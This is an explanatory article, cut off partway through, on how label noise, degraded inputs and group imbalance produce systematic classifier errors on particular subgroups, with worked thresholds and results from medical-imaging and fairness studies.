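# Noisy labels, low-quality inputs and group imbalance as causes of systematic model failure, and how to tell them apart

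## Systematic errors and the data defects that cause them

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort chest X-rays into those with and without a collapsed lung, or scanned pages into letters, invoices and forms. Researchers call a classifier's mistakes systematic when they are concentrated in one recognisable group of cases, such as images from one make of scanner or patients with one subtype of a disease.

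Errors like these often start in the data. The group's labels may be wrong, its inputs may carry too little information for anyone to get the answer right, or the training data may contain too few examples of it. Each defect needs a different repair. Relabelling corrects wrong labels, for example, but blurred images may need a sharper scanner. All three defects can produce a high error rate on the group, so the error rate alone is not enough to tell them apart.

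### Learning from an average

Supervised learning uses examples that each pair an input with a label, the category that a person or a program recorded for it. Developers split these examples into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they hold back from training to estimate how often the model will be right on new cases.

Training is a search for good parameter values. An algorithm changes the model's parameters, written together as $\theta$, step by step to bring down the average loss, where the loss measures how badly the model does on one training example. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, write the outcome as

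$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} \frac{1}{N'} \sum_{i=1}^{N'} L(z'_i; \theta')$$

where $z'_1, \dots, z'_{N'}$ are the training examples and $L$ is the loss. For classifiers $L$ is usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. A confident correct answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. The standard name for the recipe is empirical risk minimisation.

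The formula treats each recorded label as correct, even when it is wrong, and gives every example the same weight, $1/N'$. These two features explain a good deal about systematic errors. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the training set and all examples start with the same loss. Halving the group's loss then lowers the average by about as much as cutting the loss on all other examples by 0.5%, so training only weakly favors a model that gets the group right.

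Test accuracy is an average too, so a model that is wrong on every member of a group and right on everything else still scores 95% if the group makes up 5% of the test set. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) evaluated a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on patient subgroups found by an algorithm. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. Some of that spread may be because the disease is more common in some subgroups, but sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model correctly identifies, does not depend on how common the disease is, and it ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. In 6 of the 17 subgroups, sensitivity differed significantly from that for other patients. The disparities were much smaller when patients were grouped by recorded patient data. The largest was for Black patients, for whom sensitivity was 0.13 above average and accuracy was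 0.03 below average.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The best-known example concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a tube called a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined an existing model trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The team then marked the drains throughout the test set and scored pneumothoraces with and without drains separately. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

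About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a chest drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed and treated. The model did badly on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

Later models still have this problem. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images for reuse in other tasks. They kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained a simple classifier on top. On small pneumothoraces with a tube in the image, the model MedImageInsight reached a sensitivity of 0.967. Without a tube, all eight models did no better than guessing. Retraining the whole network raised MedImageInsight's sensitivity on the cases without a tube to 0.720, still well below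 the 0.967 it had reached on those with one.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap for another medical model, with an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This is weaker evidence against a shortcut than it seems, because they compared sick patients with drains to patients who had drains but no pneumothorax. When everyone in a group has a drain, it cannot help a model tell who is sick. Software had also supplied the drain labels for the patients without pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images that the team checked by eye.

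### What counts as an error slice

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, a paper on finding such groups automatically, turned the idea into a formula. A slice is a group of examples that share an attribute. Write $S=1$ for examples in the slice and $S=0$ for all others. The model $h_\theta$ underperforms on the slice if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(h_\theta(X), Y) \mid S=1\right] < \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(h_\theta(X), Y) \mid S=0\right] - \epsilon$$

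where $X$ is the input and $Y$ its label. The letter $\ell$ often stands for a loss, but here it is a performance score, so higher is better. In words: average performance on the slice is worse than average performance off it, by more than a margin $\epsilon$. Eyuboglu and colleagues used accuracy as the score and set the margin at 10 percentage points. Nothing in the mathematics favours that number, and they leave the choice of $\epsilon$ to the application. An error slice, then, is a group on which the model's error rate is clearly higher than on the remaining data.

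Other papers use different comparison groups. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, compare members of a class that have the attribute with members of the same class that lack it. *LADDER* (2024) compares the slice with the whole class, including the slice itself, which shrinks the gap. If the slice makes up a share $q$ of the class and has error rate $e_S$, and the rest of the class has error rate $e_R$, then the whole class has error rate $q e_S + (1-q) e_R$, and the slice exceeds it by only $(1-q)(e_S - e_R)$. For a slice that makes up half its class, an 18-point gap becomes a 9-point gap, which falls below a 10-point margin even though the model and data are the same.

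None of these inequalities refers to the cause of the errors. Wang and colleagues also require the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason", which is a much stronger condition. For example, the group "photographs taken at night" can satisfy the Domino formula even if some of its errors come from blur and others from bad labels.

### Three ways to build a failing group

To test methods for finding slices, Eyuboglu and colleagues needed many models that failed on known groups, so they planted defects. They sorted the defects into three types and built 1,235 test settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and one or more planted slices.

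| Slice type | What the experimenters did | Range | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | made one subclass a small part of its class | 1% to 10% of the class | 202 |
| Correlation | sampled the data so that the label went along with another attribute | correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 | 706 |
| Noisy label | gave wrong labels to examples of one subclass at random | 1% to 30% of the subclass | 327 |

For natural images, the rare slices came from ImageNet, whose categories form a hierarchy of classes and subclasses. The correlation slices came from CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 face photographs annotated with 40 attributes.

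Planting a defect in a group does not guarantee that the model will do badly on it. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) examined the 886 publicly available settings and found that the supplied model did better on some of the slices than it did on average overall. This is unsurprising at the low end of the ranges, where only 1% of a subclass's labels are wrong.

The division into three types has been influential. Liu and colleagues still used it in 2026, with the correlation set to 0.7, the rare group to 2% of its class and the share of flipped labels to 30%. But the division has two weaknesses for anyone who wants to know what to repair.

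Correlation and rarity overlap as causes of systematic error, because a correlation between two attributes is largely a shortage of certain combinations. Suppose two attributes each occur in half of the photographs. If they are independent, each of the four combinations makes up 25% of the data. If their correlation is 0.8, 45% of the photographs have both attributes, 45% have neither, and each mismatch makes up only 5%. A model that relies on one attribute to predict the other goes wrong on these rare mismatches, such as pneumothorax without a drain. At a correlation of 0.2, the mismatches still make up 40% of the data, so the shortage is mild, but the remedy is still to add examples of the scarce combinations.

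The other weakness is that none of the three types covers low-quality inputs. They all change which examples are in the dataset or how they are labeled, but not the images themselves. The accompanying survey of 13 published failures doesn't add such a category: it lists seven correlation slices, five rare slices and one with noisy labels. The earlier list by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had four items, including "subtle discriminative features", which Domino dropped. Their hip-fracture model caught 98.1% of fractures overall and 90.0% of the subtle ones, though rarity may have contributed, since subtle fractures were only 6% of the total. A sharp X-ray of a subtle fracture is still not a low-quality input, because it contains the information, however faint, that a low-quality input has lost.

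Newer evidence suggests that the physical properties of the image should be considered separately. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped X-rays by how the signal divides between coarse structure and fine detail, without using the diagnosis or the model's output. Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and mix of labels, at times nearly twice as much. This doesn't show that the failing images had lost information, because the models had trained on X-rays from a single source and an unusual signal may only indicate an unfamiliar scanner. In a few cases, the models also performed better on the images with the most unusual signals than on the rest.

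### Sorting by what needs repair

A scheme based on three data defects avoids both weaknesses. Label noise means recorded labels that differ from the true ones, and it is group-dependent when its rate differs between groups. A low-quality input is an image, recording or scanned text that has lost information needed for the right answer. Group imbalance means unequal numbers of training examples across groups, or across combinations of group and label. This broad definition covers most of what Domino calls correlation slices. The correlated feature, such as the drain, is a spurious correlation if it is associated with the label in the training data but nothing in the task itself requires that association.

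Researchers who work with tabular data have arrived at nearly the same list. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) model missing values, which are a clear case of lost information, along with label errors and selection bias. Their results also give a reason to expect such defects to cluster in particular groups. In 398 public census tables, they used the other columns to predict which entries in a column would be missing. The predictions had an F1 score above 0.9 (1 is perfect) for 91% of the columns with missing values.

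Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, instead classify dataset biases by the mechanism that makes groups differ. Their annotation disparities are group-dependent label noise. Their prevalence disparities, where a disease is more common in one group than in another, appear as an imbalance between combinations of group and label. Their presentation disparities don't correspond neatly to any of the three defects. For example, if one clinic refers patients for a scan early and another late, the same disease looks different in the two groups, even when every label is correct and every image is sharp. This case is hard to place in a scheme built around repairs, because it is not obvious what to repair.

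### Faulty examples and faulty collections

Label noise and low-quality inputs are defects of single examples, while group imbalance is a defect of the dataset as a whole. Yu and Luo (2026) make this distinction with unusual precision in *CaDO*, a system that repairs datasets of causal-reasoning questions, because a program can compute the correct answer to each question from its text.

They count an individual example as defective if its recorded label differs from the computed answer, if the explanation supplied with it does not lead to that answer, or if its text, like an image too blurred to read, does not determine an answer. Such defects occur even in data generated by programs. In CLadder, one of the datasets they work on, 2,766 of 8,532 explanations contain arithmetic that is off by more than 0.05.

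A dataset can be defective even when every example in it is correct. Yu and Luo name three such defects. Let $p_t$ be the share of question type $t$ in the dataset and $\pi_t$ its share in the target distribution, the mix of questions that the model ought to handle. A coverage gap exists when $p_t$ is far below $\pi_t$. Label skew exists when the answers within one type are far from balanced, for instance when nearly all of them are "yes". A shortcut cue is a sentence that tends to appear with one answer but carries no causal information, the text equivalent of the chest drain.

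Defects at different levels have to be found in different ways. A careful reader can find a wrong label by looking at one example. Finding a coverage gap requires counting the examples and also choosing $\pi_t$, which is part of the definition. If a hospital's archive matches its patients perfectly, it has no coverage gap by that standard, but it may still contain only twelve cases of some disease, too few for a model to learn from.

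### Defects in the training set, the test set or both

The formula for an error slice compares predictions with recorded labels, so its verdict also depends on the quality of the test data.

A clean test set exposes what a model has learned wrongly from a defective training set, but if only the test set is defective, the model may be fine. ImageNet-Hard is a set of difficult test images, and according to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) about 36% of them have a wrong label, or 44% after correcting for wrong labels that the human checker missed. Such figures arise because selecting images that models fail on also selects images that the models classified correctly but that had the wrong label.

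A defect is hardest to notice when it occurs in both the training set and the test set. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents, has 400,000 pages in 16 categories. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all of them and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Yet the highest accuracy reported on the benchmark is 98.8%. If the test set has the same rate of wrong labels as the whole, that model disagrees with the labels on 1.2% of test pages while 10.5% of the labels are wrong, so it must give the same wrong answer as the label on at least 9.3% of pages. It could learn these errors because the training set contains them too. It could also have trained on many of the test pages, since 35.2% of them have an identical or almost identical page in the training set.

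A classifier that gave every page its true category would score about 69% on pages labelled as letters and so appear to have an error slice there, while one that had learned the labelling mistakes would appear to have none.

Experiments that deliberately add defects also differ in which data they corrupt, so their results are not interchangeable. Zhu and colleagues note that the earlier benchmark JENGA corrupts the test data and keeps the training data clean, while another study assumes the same distribution of errors in both.

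### Causes that resemble data defects

Some groups fail for reasons other than data defects. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) describes a hypothetical classifier that is 95% accurate but keeps failing on one subgroup, and lists four possible explanations: noisier labels, a shift in the data that training did not cover, missing context, and an internal representation that merges cases that must be kept apart to classify the subgroup correctly. Only noisy labels and, under a broad reading, missing context are data defects in the sense above.

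True ambiguity differs from label noise because an ambiguous example has no single true label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly 40% of the images studied, annotators chose some other label at least as often as the official one. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that disagreement over whether a text is toxic or hateful often reflects several legitimate readings of it.

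A change of distribution after training means that the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hip-fracture model used at a new hospital, where the signature of the old scanner no longer helps it make predictions. The training data may still have been a fair sample of the first hospital's data.

Model-side causes lie in the type of model, the training objective, the optimisation or the random seed, with the data held fixed. Jones and Glocker use a thought experiment to separate these causes from biased data. A model with no error on its own dataset would still reproduce any bias in that dataset, but it would have no model-side errors.

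### Two cases on the border

If an annotator mislabels a photograph because it is blurred, the photograph has both a low-quality input and a wrong label, and the first defect caused the second. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) treats a similar case as label noise. In its example, a poor scanner in an under-resourced clinic makes lesions harder to identify, so the clinic's labels are less accurate. One could equally call this a problem of low-quality inputs.

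One experiment shows how label noise differs from low input quality. Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026), in *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, asked 104 volunteers to outline objects in photographs of five underwater scenes, each at three levels of murkiness. The correct outlines came from pictures of the same scenes in clear water. The murkier the water, the more objects the volunteers missed. Replacing their outlines with the correct ones would remove the label noise, but the images would still be murky. Whether that would be enough depends on how much a viewer can still make out, which varied within a single picture. In each of the five murkiest images, the best outline overlapped the correct one by 89% to 97%, nearly always for an object close to the camera. If volunteers miss an object like that, relabelling fully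 fixes the error. But if the murk hides an object completely, the image lacks the information a model would need to predict the correct label.

Domino lists annotators' lack of expertise on certain subsets among the sources of label noise. Rare diseases are a likely example, so rarity and bad labels will often occur together, but they don't always. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Degenerative joint disease was common, at 43% prevalence, but only 60% of its cases were labelled abnormal, and the model's AUC on it was 0.76, against 0.91 overall. Its signs are also subtle, which may explain part of the low AUC. Metal hardware was much rarer, at 11%, but it had better labels and is easy to see in an image, and the model's AUC on it was 0.98.

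A disease can be both rare in the training data and often mislabelled, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training images show the disease and annotators miss it in 30 of them. Expert relabelling raises the number of correctly labelled cases from 70 to 100, but the disease still appears in only 1% of the images. Collecting another 1,000 cases labelled by the same annotators ends the shortage but adds about 300 wrong labels, so about 30% of cases are still mislabelled.

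## Wrong labels concentrated in one group

If annotators' only mistake is to label 30% of patients with a disease as healthy, a model trained on those labels tends to make the same mistake. How often it does so, and on which patients, depends on how many labels are wrong and how the wrong labels are distributed.

### Kinds of label noise

Researchers classify label noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends on.

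| Kind | The chance of a wrong label depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | nothing | a clerk sometimes hits the wrong key |
| Class-dependent | the true class | annotators miss sick patients but never call a healthy patient sick |
| Instance-dependent | the input itself | annotators go wrong more often on confusing images |
| Group-dependent | the group, and often the true class too | one clinic has less experienced radiologists |

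*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) defines uniform and class-dependent noise for tasks with two classes. Under uniform noise, both classes have the same flip rate, which is below 50%. Under class-dependent noise, the two rates differ and add up to less than 100%. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) lets the rates vary by group as well as by class.

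*Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) puts group-dependent and instance-dependent noise in a single category. That is reasonable for groups that are visible in the input, such as images from one make of scanner, but less so for groups that aren't, such as patients on low incomes if nothing in their X-rays sets them apart. The experiments below show that a model behaves very differently on these two kinds of group.

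Group-dependent noise can come from random slips or from a different labelling policy. Jones and Glocker give an example of a policy difference, in which a language model extracts disease labels from radiologists' reports and the quality of the labels depends on the language of the report. Repeated labelling reduces errors from random slips but not from a policy. If three annotators each make independent mistakes on 10% of images, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. But if a program extracts the wrong label from a report, running it three times will probably give the same wrong label each time.

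### How missed cases move the decision boundary

Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that an example with input $x$ is positive. Suppose positives become negatives at rate $r_1$ and negatives become positives at rate $r_0$. A recorded positive is then either a true positive that kept its label or a true negative that lost it, so its probability is

$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-r_1)\,\eta(x) + r_0\,(1-\eta(x)) = r_0 + (1-r_0-r_1)\,\eta(x)$$

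A model that fits the recorded labels as well as possible predicts "positive" when $\tilde\eta(x)$ exceeds 0.5. Solving for the true probability gives the condition

$$\eta(x) > \frac{0.5 - r_0}{1 - r_0 - r_1}$$

which Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, state as a lemma. With correct labels the threshold is 0.50. Some other values:

| Positives flipped ($r_1$) | Negatives flipped ($r_0$) | Threshold on the true probability |
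|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.62 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.50 |

When annotators miss a quarter of the sick patients, the model fails to flag those whose true probability of disease lies between 0.50 and 0.67. It still flags the clear cases, because a patient whose X-ray leaves no doubt has a 75% chance of a positive label. If every image settled the diagnosis, 25% one-sided noise would not harm an ideal classifier. But the threshold rises quickly as annotators miss more patients. Once they miss half of the sick patients, no patient has more than a 50% chance of a positive label, so the model can call everyone healthy without losing accuracy on those labels.

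The noise doesn't change the order in which an ideal model ranks patients, because $\tilde\eta$ rises whenever $\eta$ does. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on sorting particle signals in astronomy, also states that under class-dependent noise one can learn the best scoring function directly from the noisy labels, and only the decision threshold is hard to find. A model trained on such labels can therefore have an excellent AUC and still miss many patients.

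If the flip rates are known, the errors are easy to correct by moving the decision threshold. The true probability is 0.5 exactly when the noisy one is $(1 - r_1 + r_0)/2$, so with $r_1 = 0.25$ and $r_0 = 0$ the model should predict "positive" above 0.375. Natarajan and colleagues instead built the correction into the loss and reached over 88% accuracy on artificial data with 40% of the labels corrupted.

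Usually nobody knows the error rates. A patient with a 0.375 probability of being labelled positive might have an even chance of disease and annotators who miss a quarter of all cases, or a 37.5% chance of disease and annotators who miss none. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that in most classification problems, noisy labels alone are not enough to identify the right decision rule. Poyiadzi and colleagues add outside knowledge by asking an expert to pick out cases that are truly fifty-fifty. A model fitted to clean or uniformly noisy labels should give these cases a probability of about 0.5, so a value near 0.375 suggests missed positives. Their test works for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and they acknowledge that such cases may be hard to find.

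### Why evenly spread errors still do harm

When both classes have the same flip rate $\tau$, the threshold is $(0.5-\tau)/(1-2\tau)$, which equals 0.5 for every $\tau$ below one half, so the noise doesn't move the ideal boundary. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) generalizes this to any number of classes, proving that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones if the noise doesn't change the most probable class at each input.

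How much label noise a classifier can tolerate depends on where the errors go. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the true class stays the most common label until 90% of labels are wrong. If all the errors in a class go to one neighbouring class, the limit is 50%. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, exceeded the first limit by giving every handwritten digit in a training set a randomly chosen wrong label. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had in effect learned which digit each image was not.

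These theorems describe an ideal classifier with unlimited data. In a finite training set, noise weakens the signal. At $\tau = 0.3$, a true probability of 0.60 becomes a noisy probability of 0.54, so the distance from the boundary shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so a model needs about six times as many examples to place such cases on the correct side of the boundary, and a large group may have more than enough.

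Neural networks can also fit wrong labels one by one. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) recounts two findings from 2017. Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit pure noise perfectly, and Arpit and colleagues showed that they learn the real patterns in the data first. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes two phases in training on partly wrong labels. At first the network predicts the true class even for many of the mislabelled examples. Later it memorises their wrong labels and loses much of that early accuracy.

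Networks tend to fit correct labels before random errors because of how training works. Each step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. Correctly labelled examples of a class resemble one another, so they move the parameters in similar directions, while the effects of random errors point in many directions and largely cancel. Once the network fits the correct labels, their losses are close to zero and they have little further effect on the parameters. Most of the remaining loss comes from the wrong labels, and a large enough network can reduce it only by learning them individually.

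This is a reason to stop training early. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that, for a two-layer convolutional network, stopping at the end of the first phase keeps the test error low. Several methods for finding mislabelled examples also rely on the order in which a model learns examples.

There are exceptions, though. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on arithmetic such as addition modulo 113, with some of the answers wrong. In the first epochs (passes through the training data), the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones. A three-layer network trained on handwritten digits did the same. Liu and Lu link this to full-batch training, where every step uses the whole training set. Most image models train on small batches, so it isn't clear how often the exception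 matters in practice. The same experiments suggest that memorisation can hide what a network has learned without destroying it. Some networks trained on 80% wrong answers could solve new problems almost perfectly after Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights.

The other exception, which matters more for groups, is label errors that follow a pattern. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compares human annotators' real mistakes on small photographs with artificial errors at the same rate, and finds that networks memorise the human mistakes more easily. People tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images, so their errors share features that a network can learn. Errors that all fall on one recognisable group have even more in common. A network can learn "dense tissue, except on images from this scanner" like any other pattern, and may learn it early.

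### When the errors stay within the group

Whether the network can learn such an exception depends on subgroup separability: how accurately group membership can be predicted from the input. Jones and Glocker start from the law of total probability. For an image $x$, label $y$ and group $a$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

For a given image, the chance of a positive label is an average of the chances within each group, weighted by how likely the image is to come from that group. If the image identifies the group, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, and the model can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image contains no information about the group, the weights are the groups' shares of the data, and the model applies the same blended rule to every patient.

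Suppose the affected group makes up 20% of the data, annotators miss 25% of its positives, and the groups are otherwise alike. If the groups are fully separable, the affected group gets a threshold of 0.67 and everyone else keeps 0.50. If they are inseparable, the flip rate averages 5% across all the data, and the threshold for everyone is $0.5/0.95$, or about 0.53.

If patients in the affected group have a 60% chance of disease, a model that recognises the group calls them all healthy, while a model that can't recognise it calls them all sick, as a model trained on correct labels would. So the affected group is better off when the model can't identify it, and everyone else is only slightly worse off unless the affected group is large. If it makes up 80% of the data, the pooled flip rate is 20% and the common threshold is about 0.63, so a minority with perfect labels is harmed almost as much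 as the group with the bad ones.

When the model cannot tell the groups apart, wrong labels in one group raise the errors of all groups alike, so comparing the groups' error rates does not show which group has the wrong labels.

### The 25% mislabelling experiment

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested this reasoning on eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute. They first trained classifiers to predict the attribute from the image and used the AUC to measure separability.

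| Images | Separability (AUC) |
|---|---|
| Retina photographs, PAPILA | sex 0.642, age 0.812 |
| Skin images, HAM10000 | sex 0.723, age 0.803 |
| Skin images, Fitzpatrick17k | skin type 0.891 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | age 0.920, race 0.936, sex 0.980 |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC | age 0.930, race 0.951, sex 0.986 |

They then relabelled a random 25% of the positive patients in one group as negative. Depending on the attribute, the group was women, patients aged 60 or over, patients with darker skin or non-white patients. For each pair, they trained ten disease classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all twenty on unaltered labels.

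Where separability was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above 0.9, the affected group's accuracy fell further as separability rose. The other group's accuracy fell significantly only for sex in MIMIC, the most separable pair. Jones and colleagues think the model had learned separate rules for men and women, which left it with less data for each.

The result fits the theory, but the type of image could explain some of the difference, because all six pairs above 0.9 in the table are chest X-rays and all five below it are photographs of skin or retinas. PAPILA is also the smallest dataset, so a real drop in accuracy there could easily have gone undetected.

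The team also tested the mechanism more directly by retraining only the last layer of each disease model to predict the patient's group. Models trained on altered labels held more information about the group when the images contained more of it, while models trained on the original labels showed no significant association. The wrong labels seem to have led the networks to learn to distinguish the groups.

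### The same test within one dataset

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* avoids the confusion with image type by using one collection of mammograms. The task was to tell dense breast tissue from less dense tissue. The separable groups were images from three makes of scanner, which a classifier could tell apart perfectly. For comparison, the researchers split the same images at random into three equal groups that no classifier could tell apart. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the milder of the two dense categories as not dense.

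They also varied the labels in the validation set, a third portion of the data that they used to choose the decision threshold. They set the threshold to allow false alarms on 10% of the validation images without dense tissue. The table gives the affected group's sensitivity.

| Group with wrong labels | Share of images | No wrong labels | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and validation |
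|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| Random third | 33.3% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

The random third contained more wrong labels than the Fujifilm and GE groups combined, yet performance barely dropped when the validation set was clean. This is good evidence that separability matters independently of the number of wrong labels.

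One-sided noise moves the threshold without spoiling the ranking, which explains the rest of the table. Wrong labels lower the model's scores for dense tissue on the affected scanner. Hologic images make up most of the validation set, so when their validation labels are correct, the chosen threshold drops along with their scores and sensitivity hardly changes. Fujifilm images are too few to influence the threshold, so when their scores drop, the threshold that suits Hologic is too high for them. Their false alarm rate also fell, from 0.069 to 0.013, as expected when the threshold is too strict.

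Biased validation labels remove this protection. Dense Hologic images recorded as "not dense" still get fairly high scores, so they count as false alarms, and the threshold has to rise to keep the false-alarm rate at 10%. Sensitivity on Hologic images then falls to 0.518. In the random split, sensitivity also fell in the two groups with perfect labels, to about 0.83.

A hospital can therefore undo most of the damage with a modest set of carefully checked validation labels if the affected group is the majority. The checked labels do little for an affected minority unless the hospital also sets a separate threshold for that group.

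### Outlines drawn too small for one group

In image segmentation, a model marks which pixels belong to an object, and the label is a mask, an outline that an annotator fills in. Annotators may consistently draw one group's outlines too tight or too loose. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, simulated this with 30,000 photographs of faces. They left the men's masks unchanged and shrank a chosen share of the women's masks at the edges. They scored predictions by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct masks divided by the total area they cover.

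When half of the women's masks were shrunk, a standard model scored 5.5 points lower on women than on men, measured against the correct masks. When all of them were shrunk, the gap was 21.0 points. As in the classification experiments, the bias made the network encode the group more strongly. The distance between the average internal representations of men and women grew from 7.5 to 19.0.

Parikh and colleagues made use of this. During training, their network receives each person's group and learns a separate adjustment of its internal features for each group, so that it can model the two drawing styles separately. When it makes predictions, it applies the men's adjustment to everyone.

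| Method | Gap with half of the women's masks shrunk | Gap with all of them shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.5 | 21.0 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 6.6 | 21.3 |
| Bootstrapping | 5.8 | 21.1 |
| Conditioning on the cleaner group | 0.5 | 8.9 |

Generalised cross-entropy and bootstrapping are standard defences against label noise. The first limits the influence of labels to which the model assigns a very low probability, and the second mixes each recorded label with the model's prediction. Both assume that the model's predictions are a useful check on the labels, which is true when errors are scattered. Here the errors all shrink the masks of women, a group the network can recognise, so it learns to draw women's outlines too small and no longer assigns the wrong masks a low probability. When all of the women's masks are shrunk, the training data contains no correct masks of women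 to offset the error.

Fairness constraints, which push a model towards equal treatment of the groups during training, didn't help on the faces either, leaving gaps of 5.6 to 5.8 points when half of the masks were shrunk. One reason is that some of these constraints measure equality with the biased labels. Wang, Liu and Levy give a small example in which group A has perfect labels and a quarter of group B's are wrong. The best unconstrained classifier finds all of A's true positives and two thirds of B's. If it has to find equal shares of the *recorded* positives, the best it can do is 50% in each group. Measured against the true labels, it then finds only half of A's positives and the same two thirds of B's.

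Conditioning has limits too. Someone has to know or guess which group has the better labels. An automatic version picks the group with the lower loss early in training, but that could be the group with easier images. The method also needs the drawing style to correlate with the group. When Parikh and colleagues altered 85% of the women's masks and 65% of the men's, conditioning cut the gap only from 8.9 to 7.0 points. On microscope images of cells, with two styles that human annotators had used, it cut the gap from 4.4 to 3.6, while a plain fairness constraint lowered it to 3.4.

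Conditioning looked less impressive, even on the faces, in a further comparison with a smaller training set and a single run per method. It left a gap of 6.4 points, compared with 10.7 for standard training. Training only on the men reduced the gap to 1.3 points, which worked because outlining a face is much the same task for men and women. Discarding one group's images would be risky for a disease that looks different in the two groups, because only those images would show the difference. Fine-tuning the standard model on a small set of correct masks reduced the gap further, to 0.5 points.

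## Low-quality inputs

A correct label is of limited use if the image does not show what the label describes. When a retina photograph is too blurred to show the blood vessels, an expert can still get the right diagnosis from the patient's file, but the model has nothing to recognise in similarly blurred photographs.

### What blurring does to the best possible classifier

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach from the given inputs. Let $x$ be a sharp image, $y$ its label and $z$ a degraded copy of $x$, made without looking at the label. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove for two classes that

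$$E^*(x) \le E^*(z)$$

where $E^*(x)$ is the Bayes error for the sharp images and $E^*(z)$ the Bayes error for the degraded ones. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the sharp image can blur it and then apply the best classifier for blurred images, so the sharp image can't be the worse starting point. The same argument works for any number of classes.

Degradation lowers the best achievable accuracy only when it makes inputs with different best answers look alike, so an image can be too poor for one task but adequate for another. Suppose a clinic has two equally common kinds of image, one with a 90% chance of disease and one with a 20% chance. The best classifier that can tell them apart is wrong 15% of the time. If blur makes them indistinguishable, every image has a 55% chance of disease and the best classifier is wrong 45% of the time. But if the chances are 90% and 80%, the best classifier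 is wrong 15% of the time with or without the blur, because the best answer is "disease" for both kinds.

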